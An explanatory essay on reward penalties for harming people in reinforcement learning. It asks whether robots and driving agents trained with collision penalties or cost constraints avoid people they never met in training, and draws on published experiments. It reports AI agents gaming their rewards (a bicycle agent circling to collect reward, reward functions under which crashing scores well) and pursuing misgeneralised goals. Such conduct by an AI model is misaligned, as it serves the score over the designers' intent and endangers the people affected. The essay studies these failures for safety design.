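# Reward penalties for harming people: whether trained agents extend them to people they never met in training

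## Penalties, learned behaviour and people absent from training

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, usually in a simulator, and a program gives each action a numerical score. A learning algorithm then adjusts the machine so that actions that led to high scores become more frequent. Engineers use this method for robots, driving systems and game characters. Where people are present, they commonly subtract a large number from the score whenever the machine hits someone. Machines trained this way generally learn to avoid the people in the simulator. Whether they also avoid people unlike any they met there depends on several steps between the penalty and the machine's behaviour.

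A delivery robot's makers might train it in a simulated warehouse, among adults in bright vests who walk at a steady pace along marked aisles. A shop might later use it to deliver parcels on a street with children in it. The software that picks the robot's movements is the *agent*. Several times a second it receives an *observation* (a camera image, some distance readings, its own speed) and picks an action, such as a turn or a change of speed. The *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action from an observation. Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a policy as a function that gives each available action a probability in each state. A state is the full situation, and the robot's sensors may show only part of it. In most current robots of this kind, the policy is a neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights.

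The agent receives a *reward* after each action, such as −1 for every step that passes, +50 for delivering the parcel and −100 for touching a person. The −100 is a *penalty*, a negative reward tied to a specified event. The rewards from one delivery, start to finish (an *episode*), add up to the *return*, and the agent is trained to raise its average return. Many algorithms also count later rewards a little less, multiplying them by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. The average is taken over the *training distribution*, meaning all the situations the warehouse simulator produces, weighted by how often each occurs, and none of them includes a child.

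*Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) gives the robot its largest reward for reaching the goal and penalises four kinds of failure. The largest penalty is for an "active" collision with a pedestrian, followed by the penalties for colliding with a fixed obstacle and for running out of time. The smallest is for a "passive" collision with a pedestrian, for which the robot is not wholly responsible.

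### What the robot takes into the street

The penalty is a line in the training program. The simulator records each worker's position, and the program subtracts 100 from the reward if the robot overlaps one of them. The learning algorithm then changes the weights so that the actions that led to the penalty become less probable on similar observations. After some millions of steps, the engineers stop training and copy the weights, but not the penalty, onto the robot. When the robot touches a child on the street, no program subtracts 100, and the weights wouldn't change even if one did.

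*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that, at least in algorithms that adjust the policy directly, reward reinforces certain computations during training, and that we should not assume the trained network holds reward as a goal. Turner also forecasts that even very capable agents will mostly not seek reward for its own sake, but this is much more speculative, and the delivery robot example doesn't depend on it. The −100 penalty leaves the robot with a tendency to act in certain ways on certain observations, and every observation that shaped this tendency included a bright vest.

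Some robots still use something like the penalty after training. They choose a path by scoring several candidates just before they move, and the score can include the training penalty with its sign reversed. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *REWARD (MIS)DESIGN FOR AUTONOMOUS DRIVING* that a cost in motion planning is a reward multiplied by −1. Engineers can also add a run-time check, a separate component that inspects each action and can replace it. Both methods rely on worse information than the simulator had, because the simulator's records contained the worker's position and the robot has to detect it with sensors.

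A planner may also score its options with a learned estimate of future reward instead of the reward function. Byrnes, in *Reward Function Design*, notes that the estimate will diverge from the reward outside the training distribution, and that for some plans a correction after the act comes too late. A robot that keeps learning in use has the same problem, because it would have to harm a child before it could learn from the penalty.

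### Why the shaping theorem gives no cover

Practitioners, including the leg-sensing robot's designers, tend to classify collision penalties as *reward shaping*, the general name for extra rewards and penalties that guide learning. The name brings to mind a well-known theorem, but that theorem guarantees nothing about harm.

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that the agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

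Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of bonus that avoids this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, for instance minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, add to its reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Moving closer now adds roughly as much reward as moving away subtracts. The discounted sum of these additions over an episode of T steps is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. By convention the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, so the sum is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's average return therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves the best policy unchanged.

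Ng and colleagues also proved that an added term of any other form may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with different estimates of how good each action is.

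A penalty for harming people, by contrast, is meant to change which policy is best. Suppose a worker is standing in the aisle, and the robot can push past in 10 steps or go round in 14. With −1 per step, +50 for the delivery and no discounting, pushing past returns 40 and going round returns 36, so the best policy is to push past. Subtracting 100 for contact changes the returns to −60 and 36, so going round becomes best. An addition to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the order of policies cannot do this. If the penalty were written as a potential, with −100 for the state of touching the worker and zero for every other state, the robot would lose 100 on contact and get 100 back on the next step, as it moved off. With discounting, the two amounts still cancel exactly.

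If contact ends the episode, a potential cannot penalise it even for one step, because the final state's potential must be zero. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured the effect in a small grid world where the agent must find a gap in a line of lava and stepping into the lava ends the episode. Their potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. It was therefore negative when the agent was partway to the goal, and ending the episode raised it to zero, even if the agent died. Halfway to the goal, a step into lava earned about +0.5 from the shaping, compared with about +0.12 for the best step towards the goal.

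Over the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with this shaping and 23% without it. With a narrower field of view, the figures were 58% and 19%. Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the potential of the cells beside the lava, which amounts to a small danger penalty in potential form, and the death rate was 56%. These results don't contradict the theorem, because walking into lava was never the best policy in that world, although it was common while the agent was learning.

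A penalty for harm is part of the task because harm, such as hitting someone, is an outcome. Knox and colleagues usefully distinguish outcomes, which a reward function should measure, from advice on how to reach them, which is shaping. They found one driving paper that penalised changing lanes, which is poor advice when a pedestrian is behaving erratically and the next lane is clear. Of the 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving that they reviewed, 13 mixed this kind of advice into the reward. They also warn that "safe" in the shaping literature means safe for learning and does not refer to avoiding harm to people or property.

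The difference also affects how designers test the agent. In classical shaping, they train it on the task reward plus an added term, then evaluate it on the task reward alone (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). If they treated the −100 penalty as that kind of term, they would judge the delivery robot only on its delivery times.

### Reliable for whom

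Knox and colleagues write the quantity that training tries to raise as

J(π) = E_{π,D}[G(τ)],

where π is the policy, τ one run of it, G(τ) that run's return, and D the distribution from which starting situations come. The formula is standard and the D is easy to read past. A policy has no single score; it has one for each distribution. A rate of harm works the same way: count the people the robot hurts per thousand encounters, under a stated D. Training lowers that rate, if it does, under the warehouse's D.

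A robot reliably avoids harming people on the street if its rate of harm is low across the people it will meet there, weighted by how often it will meet them. Operating in the warehouse without harming anyone is evidence of this only to the extent that the warehouse resembles the street.

Even a low street-wide rate can mislead if the robot hits one kind of person far more often than others. Suppose, with invented figures, that it hits one adult in 10,000 encounters and one child in 100, and that children make up 2% of the people it passes. Its overall rate is about 3 in 10,000, which might sound tolerable, but two thirds of the people it hits are children. The rate therefore needs to be reported separately for each kind of person, especially the kinds absent from training.

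An agent can also achieve a low rate of harm by doing nothing. In *Trajectory First* (2025), sharply raising the collision penalty in a task where a robot has to press a button led an existing training method to produce policies that never touched the button. Harm should therefore be measured in agents that still do a useful amount of work.

Researchers call a situation that differs from the training distribution *out-of-distribution*, which is a broad term. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) separates five things that can change between training and use: the starting situations, how the world produces observations, how the machine carries out its policy, how the world responds to actions, and the reward. The delivery robot meets at least three of these changes at once, because different people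 are present, low sun spoils the camera image, and children do not move like warehouse staff. In the benchmarks and experiments that Wibowo and colleagues examined, no single method performed best under every kind of change, and they conclude that doing well under one kind does not establish that a method will do well under another. Testing the robot on adults in dark coats would therefore be sensible, but it would provide little evidence of how the robot would behave around a running child.

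### Three failures that look alike

Suppose the robot does hit a child. At least three different things may have gone wrong, and from the pavement they look the same.

The penalty may have covered the wrong event. Perhaps the simulator checked for contact only with figures tagged as workers, or the penalty was small when the pedestrian was partly to blame, as in the leg-sensing robot's reward. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) expose this kind of error by giving each test environment two scores, the reward the agent receives and a hidden performance function that records what the designers wanted. They call a difference between the two a specification problem. They name bumping into humans among the constraints a designer might try to list by hand, but consider such lists laborious and brittle.

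Alternatively, the penalty may have been correct, but the agent learned a different goal that worked equally well in the warehouse, such as keeping clear of bright vests. This is usually called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent in new situations competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

The agent may instead have learned to avoid people in general but lacked the ability to do so in this case. For example, it may have braked too late on wet pavement or steered badly because the scene was unfamiliar.

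*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that separates losing an ability from using it to pursue the wrong goal. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, which it could do by following an expert bot. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it lost this ability and got stuck near the edge of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent crossed the obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the bot and kept accumulating negative reward, even though its observations included that reward. A penalty need not change what a trained policy does, even when the agent can observe the penalty as it happens.

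The right fix depends on whether the agent lacks an ability or has learned the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues provisionally propose that a model counts as capable of a task if a little further training brings out the skill. Ngo and colleagues (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that a better internal model of the world should reduce failures of ability, but can make things worse when the agent has the wrong goal, because it then plans more competently towards that goal. For example, a sharper camera would help a robot that cannot make out children at dusk, but if the robot has learned to steer by vests, the camera might only make it better at detecting vests. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) observes that wrong specifications and wrongly learned goals can occur together. Failures of ability and wrong goals can too, and fixing one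 would then leave the other in place.

A penalty protects a stranger only if several conditions hold. It must be large enough to outweigh what the robot gains by taking the risk. It must also apply early enough to be useful, so designers have to choose between penalising contact and penalising closeness. The agent must have encountered the harm often enough in training to learn from it. In the street, it must recognise the stranger as a person, and it must have learned a rule about people rather than about something they wore in training, such as a vest. The stranger must also behave in ways the policy can handle. Driving systems trained on enormous amounts of simulated traffic show that broad training can meet many of these conditions. Harms that nobody thought to penalise require other methods. Where the learned policy may still fail, engineers add run-time checks or start from models that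 have already learned about people from language and images.

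## How large the penalty must be

The warehouse has a gap between two racks where workers sometimes step out unseen. Cutting through it saves the delivery robot one step, worth 1 unit of reward, but the robot hits someone once in every 100 passes. With a penalty of 100, the robot loses an average of 100 × 1/100 = 1 unit per pass, so the gap and the detour score the same. The detour scores higher only if the penalty is above 100. In general, for the detour to score higher, the penalty must exceed the reward saved by the shortcut divided by the probability of harm per pass.

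With any finite penalty, therefore, the best policy accepts harm whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty. Suppose the workers become more careful, and the robot now hits someone once in 200 passes. With the penalty still at 100, using the gap incurs an average penalty of 0.5 and saves 1, so the best policy uses it every time. At 1,000 passes a day, the robot would hit five people a day on average, and no other policy would score higher. A larger penalty would make this risk not worth taking, but some smaller risk would still be worth taking for the same gain.

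Knox notes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that rescaling all the rewards leaves the best policies unchanged, so only the ratio of the penalty to the other rewards matters. Software can change that ratio without the designer noticing. Some training programs clip rewards, limiting each one to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, to keep learning stable. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for reaching the destination. After clipping to that range, the collision penalty is only as large as the reward for arriving.

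### Kilometres per crash

For driving, Knox and colleagues worked out how to convert a reward function into an accident rate. They compare three trips: the car stays parked, it reaches its destination, or it drives well until it crashes halfway. If p is the share of trips that succeed, driving and staying parked have the same value when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash),

where G is the return of each trip. This p is the *indifference point*. A car that succeeds less often than p would score higher by staying parked.

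Suppose staying parked returns 0, a successful trip +10 and a crash −90. Then 0 = 10p − 90(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9, or nine successful trips for every crash. The car also covers half of the tenth trip before it crashes, so the conversion is

km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

With trips of 1 km, driving and staying parked score equally if the car crashes once every 9.5 km, so a car that crashed every 10 km would score slightly better than one that stayed parked. To make parking the better choice for any car that crashes more than once per million kilometres, the designer would need a crash return of about −10 million, because nearly a million successful trips, at 10 units each, have to offset one crash.

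The indifference point also depends on the return from staying parked. If the car loses 5 units for sitting still until time runs out, p falls to 0.85 and the indifference point falls to about 6 km per crash, even though the crash return is still −90.

Knox and colleagues applied the test to reward functions published between 2017 and 2020. They could do the calculation for nine of the ten they studied closely. In seven of these, crashing halfway returned more than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, which they say should not be held to real-world standards. Another reward function added the car's speed in km/h to its reward ten times a second and subtracted 100 for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. At 60 km/h, the car made up for the penalty in less than a fifth of a second. On a 1 km trip, crashing halfway returned 16,900, compared with 0 for staying parked.

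The other two reward functions ranked the trips correctly but still favoured driving when crashes were very frequent. The stricter one, from the LeTS-Drive system, subtracted about 2,300 for a crash at the car's average speed. Its indifference point was still only about 1 km per crash, because the trips were 40 metres long and a car that stayed put until the time limit lost 120. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate of one crash per 2,000 km for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than that. The figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths and leave out discounting, but such errors are unlikely to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

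Later reward functions are not clearly better. *A Safety-Oriented Self-Learning Algorithm for Autonomous Driving* (2024) gives +10 for success, −5 for a collision and +1.5 for each unit of distance along the lane, so four units of progress outweigh the penalty for a crash. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives +25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these final rewards, a car that arrived on three trips out of eight and hit a pedestrian on the other five would get the same total as a parked car. The additional reward for progress favors driving even more.

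*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) gives +1 for reaching the goal and subtracts α plus a tenth of the car's speed for a collision, with α drawn at random between 0 and 3. With the highest α and a speed of 10, the penalty for a collision is 4, which cancels the reward for reaching the goal four times.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a better design. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision replaces the return for the whole stretch with −5, so the car cannot keep the reward for progress it made just before the crash. This removes much of the fault behind the seven wrong rankings, although −5 is still a finite penalty. These examples are not a survey, and a lenient reward function may not produce a dangerous car if the training method limits risk in another way. But designers still tend to describe the penalty by its intended effect. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework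 for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) assigns collisions a "large negative penalty" so that avoiding them will outweigh every other objective. Whether it does depends on what the car can gain and how likely a crash is.

### When standing still scores best

Raising the penalty to 10 million creates the opposite problem. An untrained car that crashes on half its trips now loses about 5 million per trip on average, while a parked car loses nothing. Parking scores higher until the car crashes on fewer than about one trip in a million, but the car gets no driving practice while it is parked.

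The car should stay parked if even the best achievable driver would crash more often than the designer can accept, just as people sometimes refuse to drive in severe weather. Staying parked is a failure in the case Knox and colleagues discuss, because the car could have learned to drive safely enough but stopped moving before it had the chance.

Several published reward functions have made agents too cautious to do their tasks well. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two driving baselines whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. The agent trained with one common algorithm settled on a speed near zero because driving earned it no reward. A third baseline did reward smooth driving, but its large safety penalties often made the car overly cautious. Similarly, a robot never touched its target button after its collision penalty was raised sharply.

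A huge penalty for a rare event also makes learning noisy. Suppose the car crashes once in a million trips and the penalty for each crash is 10 million. The average penalty is 10 per trip, but nearly every trip has no penalty at all. The learner would need about 100 million trips to measure its average return to within about 1 unit. With fewer, a small change in the policy can look excellent or disastrous depending on whether the sample happens to include a crash.

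Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the penalty as the car's skill grows. In the second approach, training begins with a small fraction of the penalty in the task's true reward and gradually raises it to the full value. Because this shaping is temporary, the best policy at the end of training is the one that the true reward favours. They did not test this proposal.

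In *Collision-Aware Object-Goal Visual Navigation via Two-Stage Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Lian and Zhang (2025) trained a robot to search rooms for objects, first for a million episodes without a collision penalty and then for two million with a penalty of 0.5 per collision. In simulated rooms it had not seen in training, the robot reached the object without a collision in 63.3% of episodes, compared with 60.0% for the original method and 61.2% for one with a penalty from the start. The penalty used from the start was only 0.1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty's timing from the effect of its size.

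The researchers also ran 15 trials on a real robot in cluttered rooms. The original method had no collision-free successes, a penalty from the start gave one, and the two-stage version gave four. Adding a module that warned the policy of likely collisions raised the number to 12. With so few trials, the difference between one and four is weak evidence for delaying the penalty. The warning module made a much larger difference, helped by a laser sensor that detected obstacles in the real rooms. The obstacles were furniture, not people, and the final penalty of 0.5 is far smaller than a rate of one crash per million kilometres would require.

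### Setting a limit instead of a price

Choosing a penalty by hand means guessing an exchange rate between deliveries and injuries. In *constrained reinforcement learning*, the designer chooses how much harm to tolerate, and the training algorithm looks for the price that achieves it. Harm gets a separate signal, the cost c, which might be 1 whenever the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for the policy π that solves

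maximise J_r(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r_t], subject to J_c(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d.

J_r is the average discounted sum of rewards, J_c the same average for costs, and d the limit. The most common way to solve this, the Lagrangian method, puts the limit back into the quantity that training tries to raise:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

For any fixed value of λ (the *multiplier*), this is an ordinary penalty of λ per unit of cost. But λ changes during training. After each round, the algorithm measures the cost and updates

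λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the robot causes more harm than the limit allows, λ rises, and if it causes less, λ falls. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly describes λ as "a learned price of constraint violation".

Suppose the warehouse robot passes the gap once per delivery and the designer allows one person hit per 1,000 deliveries. Training starts with the multiplier λ at zero, so the robot takes the shortcut and hits someone once in 100 deliveries. That is ten times the limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 100, the detour scores better, the robot hits nobody, and λ starts to fall. When it drops below 100, the shortcut scores better again. The algorithm finds the critical penalty of 100 without anyone calculating it, but λ keeps swinging around that value.

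The policy that earns the most reward within this limit takes the shortcut on one delivery in ten. It hits one person per 1,000 deliveries, the most the limit allows, because taking the detour more often would reduce its reward. A limit therefore permits some harm, and an agent trained to maximize reward has an incentive to cause as much as the limit permits.

The swings occur in real training too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that the standard update reacts late and overshoots because it responds only to the accumulated excess. This leads agents to break the limit during training. They added terms that respond to the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method to stop the multiplier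 from jumping between its extremes.

A self-adjusting penalty multiplier is useful because the right fixed multiplier varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 to find the largest at which agents kept at least three quarters of the return they earned with no penalty. In one task, where a simulated car drives to a series of goals past hazards, even 0.3 was too high. A self-adjusting multiplier peaked early and then slowly declined. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a button-pressing task in which a fixed multiplier either violated the constraint or made the reward collapse.

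*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares methods directly on a benchmark of eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. In these tasks, simulated robots move around while avoiding hazards or staying within limits on speed or posture. A policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode stayed below 25. The table shows the share of tasks in which each method was safe.

| Method | Easiest level | Middle level | Hardest level |
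|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% |
| Learned multiplier | 88% | 100% | 100% |

Agents trained with the learned multiplier stayed within the limit far more reliably on the harder levels, but they earned little reward. The method had the highest reward of any safe method in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with eight for the most successful method. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than relaxing it to 35 increased it.

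Other results are mixed. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of episodes broke the constraint in two of its four tasks, with returns close to the best among the comparison methods. But in *SteinGate* (2026), standard Lagrangian methods stayed above the constraint limit, and in *KFCPO* (2025), every method except the paper's own exceeded the limit in two button-pressing tasks.

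Camera images make the problem harder. In five of the eight CRAX tasks, no method that Tomilin and colleagues tried learned a useful policy from images, even without a constraint. Yu and colleagues had more success in HASARD, a benchmark built on a first-person video game. Their agents met the cost limit in all six settings, and in several they earned more reward than the human baseline at a lower cost. Constrained training can therefore produce agents that perform well while staying within a cost limit, at least in the environment where they trained.

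### Why a limit of zero is difficult

A cost limit of 25 is reasonable for battery use or motor wear, but Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that it makes no sense for collisions with people, where any cost above zero may be catastrophic. They would require a zero probability of ever incurring a cost.

When d is set to zero in the Lagrangian method, the standard update can raise λ but never lower it, because the cost, and therefore J_c(π) − d, cannot be negative. Every accident during training then raises λ permanently. When *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) replaced the usual limit of 25 with zero, training became unstable and the Lagrangian methods could not earn a reasonable reward.

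Wagner and colleagues propose a method that estimates how much a small change to the policy could reduce the cost, then requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of that reduction, which leaves room to improve the reward as well. They prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version of the method approaches the lowest achievable cost and then the highest reward possible at that cost.

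On a street, though, a robot may achieve the lowest cost by never leaving the shop. Tomilin and colleagues argue that perfect safety is sometimes unattainable for vehicles among unpredictable pedestrians, and that the aim is then to minimise unsafe behaviour. Both positions seem right, but for different machines. A warehouse can keep people out of the robot's path, so a limit of zero may be achievable. On a public pavement, somebody has to choose an acceptable rate of harm whether the robot is trained with a penalty or a constraint, though a constraint makes that choice easier to see.

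### Whose average, and over which situations

The limit applies to an average, which can hide very bad episodes. *Saute RL* (2022) measured costs in a task where a simulated car drives to a goal past hazards. A Lagrangian method had an average cost of 16.65 per episode, but one episode in ten had a cost of about 51 or more, and one in a hundred about 64 or more. The paper's own method continually tells the agent how much of its safety budget remains. This reduced the average cost to 0.22, with no cost in at least 99% of episodes, and the task reward fell only slightly. In CRAX, however, a version of this method was safe in only a quarter of the combinations of task and level.

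This average, like the street-wide rate of harm, can also hide the fact that one group suffers most of the injuries. A designer could set a separate limit for each group, but only for groups that appear in the simulator. Children do not appear in the warehouse, so they contribute nothing to J_c. Training would produce the same λ whether the resulting policy stopped for children or drove into them. Like a fixed penalty, λ has no effect after training ends.

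Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested constrained policies on new people, though these were simulated patients with diabetes. They used eight constrained methods to train agents that recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on a single patient chosen to represent an age group and type of diabetes, then tested it on nine others whose bodies responded differently to insulin and food.

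Seven of the eight methods met both safety targets on the training patients but missed both on new patients. The targets were blood sugar in the healthy range more than 80% of the time and a risk score below 5. With the standard learned multiplier, time in range fell from 85% to 75% and the risk score rose from 4.1 to 6.2. The eighth method did slightly better on the new patients, but it controlled blood sugar badly even on the training patients, keeping it in range only about 37% of the time.

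Training on one patient is a severe test, and training on a wider range of patients might well have narrowed the gap. The policies were also trained on single days but tested over seven simulated days, which may explain some of the decline. Even so, all seven policies had met the targets in training, and a doctor could not have told from their training results that they would miss them with the next patient.

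## Penalising contact and penalising closeness

A *contact penalty* applies only when the robot touches a person, so the robot loses no reward whether it passes one millimetre away or one metre away. Raising the penalty, or letting an algorithm set it, changes how much reward the robot loses by touching someone, but still doesn't penalise it for passing close by.

The two gaps do differ in travel time. Suppose the delivery robot has to travel 10 metres, a worker is standing halfway, and the two touch when their centres are 40 cm apart. Just missing the worker makes the path about 3 cm longer than a straight line, and leaving half a metre of space makes it about 16 cm longer. If every step reduces the reward, the robot scores slightly higher the closer it passes without touching the worker. The highest-scoring policy therefore only just avoids contact, whether the penalty for contact is 100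 or 10 million.

This assumes that the robot knows exactly where the worker's body will be. If workers sway by up to 5 cm, a robot that leaves a gap of 2 cm will sometimes hit one, and with a large enough penalty it will learn to keep about 5 cm away. But this gap will only be about as wide as the workers' movement in training.

A *proximity penalty* starts before contact and grows as the robot gets closer to a person. The robot now gets more reward by passing further away, until the longer path loses it more reward than the extra distance avoids in penalties. It learns to leave a gap even if nobody in training ever swayed.

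### One arm and two pillars

Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, compared the two kinds of penalty on a simulated robot arm. The arm must move its hand to a target past two upright pillars, placed so that the straight line to any target runs through at least one. The policy receives the hand's position and velocity and the target's position, but nothing about the pillars. It can still learn roughly where they are, because they stand in the same two places in every episode, apart from a random drift of up to 15 mm either way.

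The reward subtracts 0.05 for every step and applies a contact penalty of 0.2 for every step the hand spends inside a pillar. The pillars are not solid, so the hand can pass through one and still reach the target. In early trials, Hao ended the episode on contact, but arms without a proximity penalty then collided in every training episode.

The proximity penalty depends on the clearance cᵢ, the horizontal gap between the hand and the surface of pillar i, and on a margin m, which Hao set to 80 mm:

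Φ = Σᵢ ((m − max(cᵢ, 0)) / m)².

The sum includes only pillars closer than m, and only while the hand is below their tops. The penalty at each step is 1.5Φ. For one pillar, this is 1.5 at the surface, 0.375 at a clearance of 40 mm and zero at 80 mm. The penalty applies at every step the arm spends close to a pillar, so it changes which policy is best and is not potential-based shaping, even though Hao calls Φ a potential.

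Hao trained all the arms with pillars of radius 30 mm, then tested them at that radius and five larger radii, up to 55 mm. Each version of the reward had 30 training runs with different random seeds, and each trained arm attempted 50 targets. An attempt counted as a safe success if the hand reached the target without touching a pillar.

At the training radius, the safe success rate was 92.5% without the proximity penalty and 94.3% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the pillars' radius was only 5 mm larger, the rate without the penalty fell to 69.3%, while the rate with it didn't change. At a radius of 55 mm, the rates were 9.5% without the penalty and 89.4% with it. Testing the arms only on the training pillars would have given no reason to prefer one reward over the other.

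Clearances did differ at the training radius, averaging 9.6 mm from the nearest pillar for arms without the proximity penalty and 47.9 mm for arms with it. Because the policy cannot observe the pillars, it follows the same path whatever their size, so every millimetre added to the radius removes a millimetre of clearance. At a radius of 55 mm, the arms with the proximity penalty still had 22.9 mm of clearance on average. The others had none left on average by 40 mm, and many collided at smaller radii because clearances varied between runs and targets.

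Even the wider clearance was well short of the 80 mm at which the penalty begins. Just inside that distance, the penalty is almost zero, but a wider detour still takes more time, so the best path passes closer than 80 mm. A designer who wants a robot to stay half a metre from people would therefore have to start a penalty of this shape further out than half a metre.

### Would a larger contact penalty do the same?

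The proximity penalty also raises the total penalty for contact. The penalty for a step inside a pillar is at least 1.7 with it and 0.2 without it, so the improvement might have come from the penalty's size rather than its form. Hao checked this by raising the contact penalty to 5 and to 10 (25 and 50 times the original), with ten runs each.

| Penalty | Mean clearance at 30 mm | Safe success at 30 mm | At 40 mm | At 55 mm |
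|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| Contact 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| Contact 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| Contact 0.2 plus proximity | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

A contact penalty of 5 made no clear difference. With a penalty of 10, collisions at the training radius fell from 6.5% to 1.0% of episodes and the clearance grew to 17.3 mm. This is roughly the clearance one would expect from a strong contact penalty, since the pillars drift by 15 mm. Only two of the ten runs kept a safe success rate above 50% at the largest radius, compared with all 30 runs with the proximity penalty.

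Hao tried only these two larger values and can't rule out that a still larger one would work, though it might also outweigh the reward for reaching the target. Within the range tested, the form of the penalty mattered far more than its size. Constrained training should have the same problem if the constraint counts only contacts, because a near miss would still carry no penalty, whatever multiplier is learned. Hao did not test constrained methods, and constraining a measure that rises with closeness might well teach agents to keep their distance.

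Hao also trained arms that could observe each pillar's position and their clearance from it. Without the proximity penalty, these arms still collided in 83.1% of episodes at the largest radius, compared with at most 1.2% with it. Hao suggests, but did not test, that the penalty of 0.2 for a step inside a pillar was too small to make a detour worthwhile. The training pillars also never varied in size, so training did little to teach the arms what a smaller clearance reading meant.

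Arms trained with the proximity penalty also learned to avoid collisions sooner. Half of them had stopped colliding by the first check, after 15,000 training steps, while the median without the penalty was about 127,500 steps. The advantage at larger radii also appeared with two other learning algorithms, where safe success at 55 mm was about 85% with the proximity penalty and 5% or less without it. But with each of those algorithms, two of the 20 arms trained with the proximity penalty reached fewer than half of their targets.

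### A fixed buffer

The learned clearance protects against changes smaller than itself. The pillars' radius grew by at most 25 mm, about half the average clearance. When Hao halved the weight of the proximity penalty, the average clearance fell to 25 mm, and the arms collided in 42.8% of episodes at the largest radius. Doubling the weight widened the clearance to 68 mm and cut collisions to 1.4%, but three of the ten arms never learned to reach the target.

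The standard setting has drawbacks too. The hand travelled about 19% further on average (0.57 m instead of 0.48 m), and 5.7% of attempts at the training radius failed to reach the target. Hao also ran a conventional planner that reads the positions and sizes of the pillars at every step. It kept about 49 mm of clearance at every radius and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long and it reached only 90% of the targets. The planner can keep its clearance constant because it measures the pillars, while the learned policy keeps a constant distance from where their centres usually are.

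A fixed buffer can still be useful when the designer knows which errors it has to cover. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot uses a learned safety filter that corrects its movements. In training, the robot and the pedestrians each had a radius 5 cm larger than in reality, to allow for wheel slip and for noisy, delayed measurements. The robot then avoided collisions in all ten trials in which one or two real pedestrians deliberately crossed its path. The trials didn't include a comparison method, so it's unclear how much the extra 5 cm contributed.

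Widening the buffer to cover larger surprises keeps the agent out of narrow places. *Learning Adaptive Safety Margins for Visual Navigation* (2026) describes a robot with a fixed margin of half a metre that stalled at a narrow corridor. A robot that could reduce its margin got through, but did not enter an even narrower corridor.

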